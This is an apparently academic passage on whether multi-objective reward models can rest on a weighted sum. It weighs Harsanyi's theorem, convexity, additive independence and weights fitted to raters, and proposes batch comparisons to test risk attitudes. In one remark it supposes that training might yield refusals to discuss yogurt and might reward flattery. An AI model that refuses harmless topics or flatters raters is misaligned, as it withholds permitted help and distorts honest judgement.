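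Passing even a hard test shows only that a linear formula predicts how these raters choose between single responses like the ones in the test. Training may produce very different responses, such as refusals to discuss yogurt. The raters' overall judgements may also be mistaken, as when they prefer flattery. And we can't tell from choices between single responses how raters would rank lotteries over them.

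The individual weights can be unreliable even when the predictions are good. If helpfulness and accuracy scores nearly always rise and fall together, putting all the weight on one or splitting it between them gives almost the same predictions. This is an approximate version of the case in which Harsanyi's weights aren't unique. Weights that differ between topics are also hard to interpret. Raters may care more about harm in medical answers, or their judgements of medical harm may be noisier, which shrinks the score differences and raises the fitted weight.

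### What each argument lets developers claim

| Argument | What it assumes | What developers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's theorem | vNM orderings for each objective and overall, and Pareto indifference | Some weighted sum of the objectives' vNM utilities matches the overall ordering. |
| Convex set | Developers can mix policies, and average scores are the right standard | Some choice of weights leads to any efficient policy they might want. |
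| Additive independence | One decision-maker satisfies the vNM axioms and cares only about each attribute's separate probabilities | A sum of suitable functions of the attributes represents that person's priorities, including attitudes to risk. |
| Fitted weights | The test pairs resemble the responses the system will give, and the raters' overall judgements are worth following | The weighted sum predicts which responses raters prefer overall. |

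Fitted weights give developers the most practical support for a weighted sum, because the data can show that the sum is wrong. Additive independence is the only one of the three alternatives to the theorem that covers risk, but developers seldom check it. They could do so by asking raters for overall judgements that compare batches of responses instead of single responses.

Suppose two batches contain ten responses each. In both, five are confident and five are dangerous. In the first batch the dangerous responses are all hesitant, and in the second they are all confident. If raters consistently prefer the first batch, no sum of a soundness score and a persuasiveness score can match their judgement, however the developers choose the weights or transform the scores.
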